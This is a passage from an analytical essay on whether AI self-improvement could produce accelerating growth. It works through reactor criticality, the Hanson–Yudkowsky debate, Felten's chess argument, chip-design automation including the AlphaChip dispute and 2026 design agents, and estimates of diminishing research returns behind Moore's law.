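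A physicist who knew this formula could have predicted the threshold from the data by extending the trend in one divided by the neutron count, which is proportional to 1 − k and so falls towards zero as the threshold approaches. Without a theory of neutrons, a forecaster would have had no reason to plot that quantity. Yudkowsky reports that Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium.

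The speed of the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6 percent of neutrons that come out late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. Without these, k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could not sustain itself without them and could grow only at their pace. That is why the count took two minutes to double when k was 1.0006. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

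*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold for AI research. It uses the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which research gets harder, which is λκ/β in the growth law. The effects of a small extra improvement grow from one generation of AI systems to the next if this ratio is above 1, and die away if it is below 1. Just above 1, they grow so slowly that the process looks like ordinary progress. Below 1, progress can still be very fast if companies put in enough money and computing power. So the slope of a capability curve doesn't show which side of the threshold a system is on.

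In Burtsev's model, as in the reactor, delay limits the speed of growth. If an improvement takes τ years to make research better, its effects can't grow faster than ln(λκ/β)/τ per year, however much research people do. If λκ/β is 1.2 and the delay is six months, the effects take at least 1.9 years to double.

Burtsev also considers companies that learn from each other. If two companies each have a ratio of 0.6 from their own improvements and gain another 0.5 from the other's, neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have a ratio of 1.1. A forecaster who measured the feedback inside only one company would underestimate the total. The model's numerical scenarios use illustrative values, and Burtsev does not present them as forecasts.

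### Hanson's objections and his own model

In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post, Hanson objected that "recursion" could mean either a loop of growth factors that reinforce each other or accelerating growth. He said that many loops of the first kind never accelerate, and that nobody had shown that researchers speeding themselves up would produce accelerating growth. He also asked where Yudkowsky drew the line between a tremendous effect and a small one.

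Yudkowsky replied that he was comparing two versions of a system, one whose progress depends on time and one whose progress depends on what it has already achieved. He agreed that most self-improving AIs would not take off, and that a system whose research stops producing improvements could be stuck for a billion years.

The growth law supports Hanson's general point and gives the dividing line he asked for. Whether a given amount of feedback is enough depends on diminishing returns. With λ at 1 and κ at 0.75, growth is hyperbolic if β is 0.5 but fades if β is 1. Neither man estimated β in that exchange, so they could not settle which case was more likely.

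Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky's model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. His own model of machine labour, announced in 1998, shows what difference they make. In his *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, output depends on labour, computers, other capital such as factories, and the general level of technology. While computers are expensive, they only help human workers. Once computers are cheap enough to replace people, investors build machine workers for as long as it is profitable.

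With parameters Hanson considered conservative, the economy grows 4.3 percent a year before machine workers and 45 percent a year after, so its doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Human labour grows only 1.5 percent a year, while the price of computers halves every two years, so replacing people with machines raises the direct sources of growth from 2.1 to 10.4 percent a year. Reinvestment also has a larger effect. It multiplies growth from these sources by 2.1 when output can buy more machines and factories but not more workers, and by 4.3 when it can buy workers too.

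This is a large effect, but growth is exponential both before and after the change because Hanson assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate however large the economy gets. The feedback works through investment but not through research.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with accumulated production, as in Wright's law. Its results are very sensitive to small changes. When the weight of human labour in production falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, no steady growth rate exists and growth keeps accelerating. Hanson set this version aside to keep his estimates conservative. A standard economic model can therefore also produce accelerating growth, depending on whether technological progress is part of the feedback loop.

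Yudkowsky later criticized Hanson's approach for counting only the number of machine workers and leaving out faster or better-designed minds. Hanson answered that every model must omit important factors, and that he had not meant to call these negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this in general but argued that Hanson's omissions all make the forecast too low. That is plausible for the speed of growth, since all the omitted factors would add to research, but they may not add enough to overcome diminishing returns.

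### Felten's argument from chess

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in a series of posts for the university's centre for information technology policy (CITP) that diminishing returns could be strong enough to prevent an explosion. His main evidence was computer chess. Over more than thirty years, computing power and the performance of chess algorithms both grew exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in roughly a straight line.

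Felten then supposed that designing machines is like playing chess, so that each doubling of a machine's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to the speed at which it improves the next one. As an equation, with I for intelligence,

dI/dt = log I

The solution grows roughly as t × log t, which is barely faster than a straight line. Yudkowsky's simulated researchers follow an equation of the same form, with an exponential in place of the logarithm. The two men therefore represent the loop in the same way but disagree about how much additional research a better machine can do.

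Some readers objected that the straight line depends on the scale. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score 64 percent against them, whatever their level. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten acknowledged that taking the exponential of every rating would give a scale that predicts games equally well, and that chess programs improved exponentially on that scale. He preferred Elo because chess officials had chosen it long before the debate about AI, and because they divide human players into classes 200 points wide. When a reader replied that chess only ranks players and that any number attached to them is arbitrary, Felten said this was arguably correct for chess but not for tasks such as image recognition, where one can count errors.

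Neither chess scale measures how much a better machine adds to research, which is what matters for feedback. Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they measure algorithms by the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability. They still need a separate estimate of how much a more capable system adds to research.

Chess also looks different when hardware is separated from software. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, which was rated about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion. The newer program used a fifth of the computing power and was rated about 500 points higher, a lead large enough to take about 95 percent of the points in a match. Felten can answer that he had already counted better algorithms as one of the inputs. But in a self-improving system, better algorithms would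 come from the machine's own research, and the chess record doesn't show how much a more intelligent researcher would have improved them.

Felten expected progress in chess to flatten soon in any case, because programs were approaching perfect play. He cited an estimate that a perfect player would have a rating of about 3,600. The best programs at the time were rated 3,400 to 3,500 and were gaining about 50 points a year. Machine design may have a similar ceiling, but if it is far away, progress could still accelerate for a long time before reaching it.

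*Complexity no Bar to AI* criticizes this type of argument more broadly. It grants that many problems require steeply rising amounts of computing power as they get larger. But it argues that this need not make AI weak, because AI can use additional resources and a small advantage in intelligence can bring large returns.

Felten wrote that nobody can be sure whether machine design resembles chess, though he found it very plausible. He concluded that people who predict an explosion have to explain why the returns would be high enough. That is a fair demand, since Good's argument included no estimate of those returns. Neither side can get an estimate from chess, because playing chess well did not help the programs design their successors.

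## Chip-design automation and Moore's law

For decades, engineers have designed new chips with software that runs on existing ones, so computers, unlike chess programs, have helped to design their successors. The apparent strength of this feedback loop depends on which step the software speeds up and which measure of progress a forecaster chooses.

### From specification to masks

A chip begins as a specification of what it must do, how fast it must run, and how much power and area it may use. Architects choose the main parts and how they work together. Engineers then describe the circuit in code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies how values move between the chip's storage cells at each tick of the clock.

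In the next step, logic synthesis, software translates this code into a list of gates, the small circuits that perform operations such as AND and OR, and the connections between them. Synopsys introduced the first commercial program for this in 1987, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*. (EDA stands for electronic design automation, another name for chip-design automation.)

Placement then positions the gates on the silicon, and routing connects them with wires. *Design* (2011), a chapter of the industry's International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), gives 1993 as the year design teams took over automated placement and routing from the chip manufacturers. In Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, the chip-design researcher Igor Markov recalls that people once saw finding the shortest path for a wire as a distinctly human skill,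 though undergraduates now learn the algorithms for it.

Verification, or checking that the design does what it should, accompanies all these steps. Engineers run test programs on a simulated version of the chip and compare the results with a reference. They have to be thorough because sending a design to the factory can cost tens of millions of dollars, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). The paper adds that verification often takes more than half of all spending on a design. As software took over drawing circuits, much of the human work shifted to checking them. By 2001, microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as designers, according to ITRS's *Design* (2001).

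The finished layout is a data file from which manufacturers make masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the chip. In *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997), Charles Seitz compares this process to photography, since the factory can print any pattern a designer supplies. He also says that one page could legibly show a square of chip a quarter of a millimetre on a side, so a whole chip of the mid-1990s, two centimetres on a side, would have filled 6,400 pages.

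Manufacturing also needs computation. The printed pattern never exactly matches the mask, so engineers simulate the printing and change the shapes on the mask until the result is close enough to the intended circuit. ITRS notes that simulation also helps them avoid overcorrecting, since overcorrection makes masks more expensive. Engineers also use simulation to predict how much transistors will vary. Some transistors are so small that the channel carrying the current contains only a few added impurity atoms, so one atom more or less changes how the transistor behaves. Simulation lets engineers study many such variations without making a chip for each.

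People still choose the architecture, decide what to test and set the goals that the software optimizes. They also turn informal instructions into a form that a program can use. Markov gives the example of the network of wires that supplies a chip with power, which engineers sometimes describe in plain language. AI has cut the time it takes to formalize such a description from a couple of days to a couple of hours, though someone still has to check the output.

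### What the software can speed up

Design software can affect how long a chip takes to design, how much the design costs, how well the chip performs and how densely its transistors are packed. Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, which depends mainly on how small a factory can print them. Better placement wastes less space, but it can't shrink the transistors.

ITRS explains that the laws of physics and the properties of materials limit manufacturing, while design is limited by problems that no computer can solve exactly in a reasonable time. Design software therefore looks for good solutions rather than perfect ones. A new design tool is useful as soon as it exists, but a new generation of manufacturing technology arrives only when every necessary element is ready. Software that speeds up one element therefore may not make the generation arrive any sooner.

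Slow design doesn't necessarily reduce the number of transistors on a chip. Memory consists of one small circuit repeated millions of times, so it takes little design work per transistor. ITRS modelled how the share of memory on a chip of constant size would change if design productivity rose only 42 percent with each manufacturing generation. A company could keep up with Moore's law by filling more of the chip with memory, but it would have less freedom in what it built.

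### What better tools saved

The best-known estimates of the value of design software come from the same roadmap. For the 2001 edition, ITRS had the market-research firm Gartner Dataquest estimate how many gates an average engineer could design in a year. The estimate for 1990 was 4,000. By 2011 ITRS put the figure at 1.2 million, a 300-fold increase, or 31 percent a year. The table groups the innovations that ITRS lists.

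| Innovation | Year | Multiplies output per designer by |
|---|---|---|
| Automated placement and routing by design teams | 1993 | 1.4 |
| Engineers who take a block from RTL to finished layout | 1995 | 1.6 |
| Reuse of existing blocks | 1997, 1999, 2007 | 18 |
| Integrated tools from RTL to layout | 2001 | 1.6 |
| Integrated verification tools | 2003 | 1.4 |
| Modelling above the RTL level | 2005 | 1.6 |
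| Many identical processor cores on one chip | 2009 | 2 |

Most of the gain came from reusing earlier designs, which accounts for a factor of 18, and from copying the same core many times, which accounts for another factor of 2. The 1995 entry is a change in how companies organized their engineers. The remaining four entries are the closest to design automation, and they multiply to about 5, or 8 percent a year over 21 years. This division is rough because engineers also need software to fit old blocks into new chips.

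ITRS calculated design costs from the productivity figures. In 2001, the hardware for a typical handheld computer chip cost about $15 million to design, and would have cost $342 million without the innovations since 1993. In 2011, the hardware for a more complex consumer chip cost $25.7 million to design, and would have cost $7.7 billion without those innovations.

These huge savings are hypothetical. The ratio of the two costs in 2011 is 300, which is the gain in productivity since 1990. At the 1990 rate, the 48.9 million gates of the 2011 chip would have taken one engineer 12,000 years, and a company would have built a simpler chip rather than pay for that. The typical chip actually grew 16-fold in ten years, while the design work for its hardware rose from about 33 engineer-years to 41. Better methods let companies design much larger chips with teams of about the same size, but did not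 make designing a chip cheaper.

The numbers are also less reliable than they look. Design & Reuse's *How to Respond to the ITRS SoC Design Cost Slide* (2011) reported complaints at that year's main design-automation conference that the ITRS cost chart rested on data from one company and one design. ITRS itself mentions a Japanese estimate of 1999 productivity that was 6 to 12 times as high as Gartner's.

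During the same period, people in the industry feared that design would fall far behind manufacturing. William Spencer, in his half of *Engines of Progress*, reported that chip complexity was growing about 60 percent a year and design productivity about 20 percent. At those rates, design work per chip would grow nearly 18-fold in ten years. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, gives the 1997 warning's figure for growth in manufacturing capability as 40 percent a year, which would still make the gap grow almost fivefold in ten years. But he says that the industry never felt the effects. Extending the two trends was misleading because companies responded to the gap, and the ITRS table suggests they did so largely by reusing old designs.

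### Intel with computers from 1998 or 2018

None of this directly shows how much faster chips improve because engineers have better computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky tried to isolate that effect by applying his windfall test to Intel. He asked how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers in 2008 could use only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes.

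Yudkowsky did not work at Intel and said he could only guess, but he put the doubling time at 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones, instead of 18. He did not think computing power was the bottleneck in Intel's research, because he expected the company to spend far more on salaries and factories than on computers.

One commenter objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on a machine from 1998. He said chips had become so complex that engineers had to design them on computers and simulate them before manufacture, to find logic errors and ensure good performance. Better simulations, he added, had also made it possible to print smaller features.

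Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old computers together. It would spend more on them, but he expected the cost to remain a tiny fraction of its income. He conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem.

Jed, a former Intel employee with two years in process engineering, then gave a much higher estimate. In his experience, progress was roughly proportional to computing power. The slowest signal paths in a chip limit its speed, and engineers use physical simulations to find and fix them. Better simulations let engineers leave smaller safety margins. Jed also doubted that linking many old machines would work in general, because few people could write software that ran well on large clusters, and such software was hard to change.

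When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, Jed estimated that a design cycle would run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. He expected Intel's designers to use the quick experiments to try more radical designs, since releasing the same kind of chip hundreds of times as often would make little economic sense. With computers from ten years earlier, he thought they would have to be extremely cautious.

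The two estimates are compatible, because Yudkowsky was guessing at the doubling time of Moore's law and Jed at the speed of design. Jed deliberately made the conservative assumption that faster computers would not speed up work on the manufacturing process, which limits the number of transistors, because much of that work consists of physical experiments. On that assumption, the doubling time of transistor counts would hardly change, however fast the designers worked. Jed suspected that computing did help manufacturing somewhat, but he had never designed a manufacturing process and gave no figure. Yudkowsky said he had not known how heavily Intel depended on physical simulation.

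Another commenter, Tim Tyler, pointed out that the thought experiment leaves out everyone else who benefits from Intel's chips, including the people who write Intel's design software and make the other parts of its computers. If they also received machines from 2018, Intel would gain more than it would from its own new machines alone, though nobody in the discussion estimated how much more.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

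In June 2021, researchers at Google published a method in *Nature* that was later named AlphaChip. It handles one step of chip design, the placement of macros, which are large blocks such as memories. A program puts the macros on a grid one at a time. Once they are all placed, other software places the remaining gates and scores the layout on estimated wire length, density and congestion. The program learns to get better scores by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The researchers claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on all key measures.

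If that is right, the feedback loop is unusually direct. According to Tom's Hardware, Google used AlphaChip to help design three generations of its Tensor Processing Units, the chips on which it trains AI models.

Other researchers soon questioned the result. In 2022, researchers at Google claimed in a study that simulated annealing did better. This much older method makes random changes to a layout and keeps mostly those that improve it. Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, then rebuilt the missing parts of Google's code and published similar doubts in 2023.

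AlphaChip's creators replied that the San Diego team had not run the method as *Nature* described it. They said the team had skipped pre-training, in which the program first trains on other chips, and had used far less computing power, with 26 processes collecting experience instead of 512. They also said the team had tested on older chip technologies and may have stopped training too early.

The San Diego team reran the comparison with these points in mind. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a study updated since its first release, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) used Google's own pre-trained model, 256 collecting processes, twice the suggested training time and designs in 7-nanometre technology. The table gives their results for the largest version of one test chip, the Ariane processor.

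| Method | Google's score (lower is better) | Estimated wire length (metres) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.707 | 3.89 | 189 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.693 | 3.42 | 10 |
| Commercial software from Cadence | 0.992 | 3.05 | 0.08 |
| Human experts | 1.233 | 3.83 | not given |

AlphaChip ran on eight graphics processors and 576 CPU threads, while annealing used 80 threads. Cheng and colleagues expected AlphaChip to take about 2.6 times as long on their machines as on the setup Google suggests, but that slowdown explains only a small part of the difference in running time. AlphaChip narrowly beat annealing on one version of another design, MemPool, but the human layout for that version had wires 7 percent shorter than AlphaChip's.

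The table also suggests a problem with the score. Human experts do worst on it by a wide margin, yet their wires are slightly shorter than AlphaChip's. When Cheng and colleagues compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design, the score was only weakly related to the finished design's wire length and power use, and hardly related to its area and timing. So a program that optimizes this score very well may not produce a better chip.

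The re-test answers most of the criticisms, but it can't show what happened inside Google. As of November 2025, neither the data nor the code behind the *Nature* paper was fully available. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, revived the dispute by writing that AlphaChip's "superhuman chip layouts" are in hardware around the world, Communications of the ACM reported in *Updates Spark Uproar*. Use in real chips shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that they are better than what Google's engineers would have obtained with annealing or commercial software. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still treats expert-level placement as a goal and criticizes AlphaChip for learning inefficiently from its trials.

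### AlphaEvolve and the design agents of 2026

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works on programs instead of layouts. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the model then builds on the best versions. Google reports that AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity, and a faster way to multiply matrices that cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 percent. These savings are valuable to a company of Google's size, but they speed up further AI progress only slightly.

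Researchers at Berkeley built a system called ArchAgent on AlphaEvolve to design the rule a processor uses to decide which data to discard when its fast memory is full. According to Tom's Hardware, ArchAgent took two days to find a rule that improved performance by 5.3 percent over the best earlier one on a set of Google workloads. On an older benchmark that researchers had already studied heavily, it took 18 days to gain 0.9 percent. Much of the difference is probably because people had already found more of the easy improvements on the older benchmark. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, said that people still came up with the high-level ideas and guided the model.

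Agents that carry out a whole chip design appeared in 2026. Krishna and colleagues at the company Verkor gave their agent a 219-word specification for a simple processor, and it produced a complete layout in twelve hours. The agent wrote the RTL, built its own tests and compared the processor's behaviour with that of a standard simulator. In one case it found a wrong value in a register and traced it to instructions that the processor should have discarded after a jump.

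The processor is far from the leading edge. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to an Intel Celeron from 2011, and its clock speed was 1.48 gigahertz instead of the 1.6 they had asked for. They used a 7-nanometre design kit meant for research, so the result is a layout file, not a working chip. They say that a new leading-edge chip takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million. In a later report on an improved version, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), the company acknowledged that the first agent had been weak at architecture and timing and had needed a very precise specification. It also reported an objection from people in the industry that the underlying language models may have seen similar public processors in training. The new version took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running AI models.

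The largest measured gain comes from a team at Berkeley. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) let agents improve BOOM, an open-source processor core that researchers had developed for more than ten years. Some agents each studied one part of the core, such as the branch predictor, and proposed a change. Other agents wrote the code, tested it on short samples of standard benchmark programs and combined the successful changes. In less than a month the core became 2.34 times as fast, because it completed 85 percent more instructions per clock cycle and its clock could run 27 percent faster. The improved core takes up 33 percent more area.

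That is more than one doubling of performance with no change in transistor size, which shows how much performance can rise without an increase in density. Cui and colleagues confirmed the gain in instructions per tick on the full benchmark, over 30 trillion instructions, using reconfigurable chips that imitate the design. The clock speed is an estimate from design software. It is based on a 130-nanometre process, which was new in 2001, because the details of modern processes are confidential.

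The same gain is unlikely on a commercial processor, because BOOM lacked many improvements that large companies have built into their products over decades. Cui and colleagues note that even a 1 percent gain in a modern core takes extensive human effort. People also did much of the work outside the final month. They spent many months designing the procedure, and they had to change it when the agents kept returning to the same few bottlenecks.

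In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals for each stage, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents did the detailed design and verification. With this division of work, people put in a small share of the hours but still make most of the important decisions.

### Delays in the factory

Even a perfect design agent would have to wait for its chips to be manufactured. ITRS measured manufacturing time in weeks and design time in months or years, so for most of the industry's history, design took longer than manufacturing for an individual chip. As design gets faster, manufacturing makes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a chip takes 24 months, including three for manufacturing and testing. If design becomes ten times faster, the total falls to 5.1 months, which is 4.7 times faster.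 If design takes no time, the total is still three months.

A new generation of manufacturing technology takes much longer. In the mid-1990s Spencer and Seitz expected the industry to spend nearly $350 million between 1995 and 2001 on printing with shorter-wavelength light. Intel's first factory cost less than $5 million in 1970, and Spencer expected a new one to cost about $2 billion in 2000, a 400-fold increase in 30 years. Companies have to finance and build such a factory before anyone can use its chips to design the next ones.

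Burtsev's formula for AI research illustrates how such delays slow a feedback loop. If the feedback ratio is again 1.2 but the delay is three years instead of six months, the effects of an improvement take at least 11.4 years to double. A loop that depends on building new factories can therefore be strong enough to sustain itself but still be slow.

### Why the slowdown does not measure the feedback

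Moore's law slowed on several measures while this automation was spreading. The speed of individual processor cores had levelled off by 2008, as Yudkowsky noted in the discussion about Intel. The cost of a transistor also began to fall more slowly. It fell about 39 percent a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, but only about 18 percent a year in a roadmap projection for 1999 to 2014, described in the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), because each square centimetre of silicon was becoming more expensive.

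The industry's 1995 forecasts for memory were far too high. In the roadmap that Spencer presented, memory chips grew from 64 million bits in 1995 to 64 billion in 2010, but the largest memory chip that Samsung announced in 2023 held 32 billion. For processors, the growth rate depends on what counts as a chip. Nvidia's main AI chip had 54 billion transistors in 2020 and 208 billion in 2024, close to a doubling every two years. But the 2024 product joins two pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each, so the number on a single piece took about four years to double.

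Design automation could provide strong feedback even though more of it did not keep the curve straight. Under the growth law from the previous section, if research effort grows only through feedback, the shape of the curve depends on λκ − β, the difference between the strength of the feedback and the rate at which progress gets harder. A slowdown implies that this difference is negative, but we can't infer the size of either term from it.

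For example, two technologies might both start by doubling every two years, with λ at 1. In the first, feedback is weak, with κ at 0.1 and β at 0.6. In the second, κ is 0.6 and β is 1.1. κ − β is −0.5 in both cases, so the two curves are identical. Each technology improves 7.6-fold in ten years, and by then its doubling time has stretched to 5.4 years. If the engineers had been stuck with their original tools, the first technology would still have improved 6.6-fold, but the second only 4.2-fold. Feedback was important in the second case even though progress slowed just as much as in the first.

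The slowdown shows that feedback, together with everything else companies added, was not enough to offset the growing difficulty. It is too early for the design agents of 2026 to have affected the record, since a leading-edge chip takes up to three years to reach the market. Measuring the feedback itself would require comparing progress with and without the better tools, as in Yudkowsky's question about Intel, separately for design and manufacturing.

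## Whether a trend already contains its own feedback

A forecaster who only wants to extend Moore's law may not need to know how strong the feedback is. The loop between price and sales made the trend for solar modules steeper, but extending the trend still gave a correct forecast because the data already included the loop's effect. Tim Tyler, who had pointed out that Intel's suppliers also benefit from Intel's chips, thinks the same is true of computers that help to design computers.

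### Tyler's argument

Tyler set out his view in *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a blog post about Yudkowsky's report of that name. Yudkowsky had written that Moore's law shows how fast human engineers can improve chips, so faster engineers should improve them faster. Tyler objected that human engineers never did this alone. His argument has four steps:

1. Engineers have long used computers to design chips.
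2. Each generation of chips gave them better computers, which helped them to design the next generation.
3. The curve therefore records what people and computers achieved together, including the help that each generation gave to the next.
4. Anyone who extends the curve has already counted this help, so it is no reason to expect progress to rise above the curve.

The fourth step comes from a reader's summary, which Tyler confirmed. His own post concentrates on the third step. He wrote that humans, culture, machines, computers and networks together produce Moore's law, and that only the humans have stayed roughly the same. In his view, even humans think better than they used to, because their culture has improved although their genes have not. He cites the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century.

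Tyler rejects the idea of a future date on which feedback starts, but he does not expect slow progress. In another essay, *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, he argues that the process Good described has already begun, and elsewhere he counts today's companies as self-improving systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" almost as broadly, for everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it. By that definition, Tyler is right that recursive self-improvement is already happening, but the definition doesn't specify how strong the feedback is.

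The history of design software supports the first two steps, and Yudkowsky accepts them. He notes that the largest Core i7 processor had over two billion transistors, and that engineers can't design such a chip without computers. The third step follows from the first two. The fourth needs a further premise, that computers will keep helping in the same proportion as before. Similarly, a cyclist's average speed over the past hour includes the tailwind, and it predicts the next hour well if the wind stays as strong.

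### Kurzweil's graph

Yudkowsky doubts that premise because human brains, which did the thinking throughout the record, never got faster. His example is a graph by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom he met in 2001. The graph extended the historical trend of Moore's law to the points at which a $1,000 computer would be as powerful as a human brain, a thousand times as powerful, and a billion times as powerful. Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil whether it made sense to extend a trend that human engineers had produced into a period with minds a billion times as powerful as their own.

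Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. In the growth law, they match only if λκ equals β, and any other value would eventually bend the line up or down. Yudkowsky adds that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his mind since.

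Yudkowsky then considers minds that think a million times as fast as ours. He argues that physics should allow them, because signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. For Moore's law, he uses a doubling time of 18 months. If chip designers thought a million times as fast and still took 18 months to double computing speed, each doubling would take them 1.5 million years of their own time.

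That is hard to believe, but the example is about thinking, and chip makers also have to run experiments and build factories. Yudkowsky acknowledges that fast minds would also need fast tools and sensors.

Tyler's argument does not cover this case, because researchers' tools improved while the curve was rising but their brains did not speed up. The two men can therefore agree on the whole history of chip design and still disagree about the forecast. Tyler himself expects the machine part of the partnership to grow and the human part to become less prominent. The fourth step needs the help from computers to stay in the same proportion, which it will not do if he is right.

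### One curve, several laws

Yudkowsky had made a more general version of this point in 2008, in a post called *Underconstrained Abstractions* that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint in their book. He argued that past data can fit several different laws equally well, and that this happens most often with quantities that many causes produce together. Moore's law was one of his examples. It could be a law about

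- calendar time, so that density doubles every two years whatever anyone does;
- investment, so that density rises with what companies spend on research and factories, with diminishing returns;
- thinking time, so that density rises with the amount of thinking that researchers do.

All three laws fit the record because, over the years it covers, calendar time passed steadily, spending grew roughly exponentially, and researchers thought at the usual human speed. Yudkowsky found the calendar law absurd because it implies that simulated researchers running on the latest chips would have progressed on the same schedule as human ones.

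The thought experiment is a good reason to doubt the calendar law, but it gives no grounds for choosing between the other two. It also doesn't show how much faster progress would have been. To estimate that, a forecaster needs at least one quantity that drives the trend, such as research effort, and a formula relating it to the trend.

### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into the same problem when they used past data to advise governments. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a relation fitted to past data can fail once the behaviour that produced it changes, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. His example was the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high.

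A made-up case shows how a pattern in past data can mislead. Suppose unemployment is 6 percent when inflation matches what people expect, and half a point lower for each point of inflation above that. For many years people expect 2 percent inflation. In the years when it happens to be 4 percent, unemployment is 5 percent. An economist who sees only inflation and unemployment might advise the government to hold inflation at 4 percent to keep unemployment at 5. But people would come to expect 4 percent inflation, and unemployment would return to 6 percent. The economist could not have learned this from the data, because expectations did not change during the years the data cover.

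Yudkowsky reports that something like this happened in the United States. The Phillips curve came from a period when the Federal Reserve, the central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When it stopped trying, to reduce unemployment, employers and employees began to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. By the 1970s the country had both high inflation and high unemployment. Many Keynesian economists attributed this mainly to other causes, but the argument's logic doesn't depend on this one case.

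The usual remedy is to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Yudkowsky wants to do the same for Moore's law. The speed of researchers is like expectations in the example, because it affects the result but did not vary in the data. He proposes looking for a relation between thinking and progress that would still hold if minds became faster, larger or better designed. Hanson distrusted such unobserved quantities unless they had first proved useful in familiar cases.

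The Lucas critique shows that the old curve may fail, but not in which direction. Yudkowsky needs a separate premise, that faster researchers make faster progress, to conclude that the new curve will be steeper. He mentions a complication, which is that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep up with the pace the industry expected, while the underlying problems became harder at an irregular rate. A company with faster researchers could then decide to meet the same schedule with fewer of them, and Moore's law would not speed up at all. Yudkowsky thought this could be tested, because somebody at Intel must have made those decisions, but he knew of no accessible data.

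### The research effort behind Moore's law

Economists have since measured research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research effort by first adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment. They included companies that have since faded, such as Fairchild, because leaving these out would make the early effort look too small. Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the total in 1971. They then divided the spending by the average income of men with a college degree to get the number of such people the money could have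 hired.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses a steady growth rate of 35 percent a year for the number of transistors on a chip from 1971 to 2014, the continuous rate that corresponds to a doubling every two years. Since research effort rose 18-fold and the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. If Moore's law has slowed, productivity fell by more.

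The growth law turns these figures into an estimate of diminishing returns. Since the growth rate was steady, the effect of growing effort, λ × 6.8 percent a year, must cancel that of diminishing returns, β × 35 percent a year:

β/λ = 6.8 / 35 ≈ 0.2

Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1, which gives a β of about 0.2 for semiconductors. This is the lowest value they report, apart from one of their two estimates for cotton. For soybean yields they get 3.8 to 6.3. Research productivity fell quickly in semiconductors because density improved so much, not because each improvement made the next one especially hard.

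### How solid the estimate is

The factor of 18 depends on which spending counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions, and their critics proposed others. The table gives the value of β/λ for each definition, again assuming density grows 35 percent a year.

| What counts as research effort | Rise from 1971 to 2014 | Growth per year | β/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 |
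| Spending weighted by the share of patents in semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 |
| Broader spending, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 |
| Half of the 8-fold rise, because semiconductors found other uses | 4-fold | 3.2% | 0.09 |

The last row comes from Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They point out that companies now also do semiconductor research for solar cells and sensors, and they suppose that this work accounts for half of the relevant patents. They add that if talented people left for software, the average chip researcher might produce a quarter as many ideas, which would cancel the 4-fold rise in effort. If large, old companies also make research twice as difficult, effective effort would have fallen by half.

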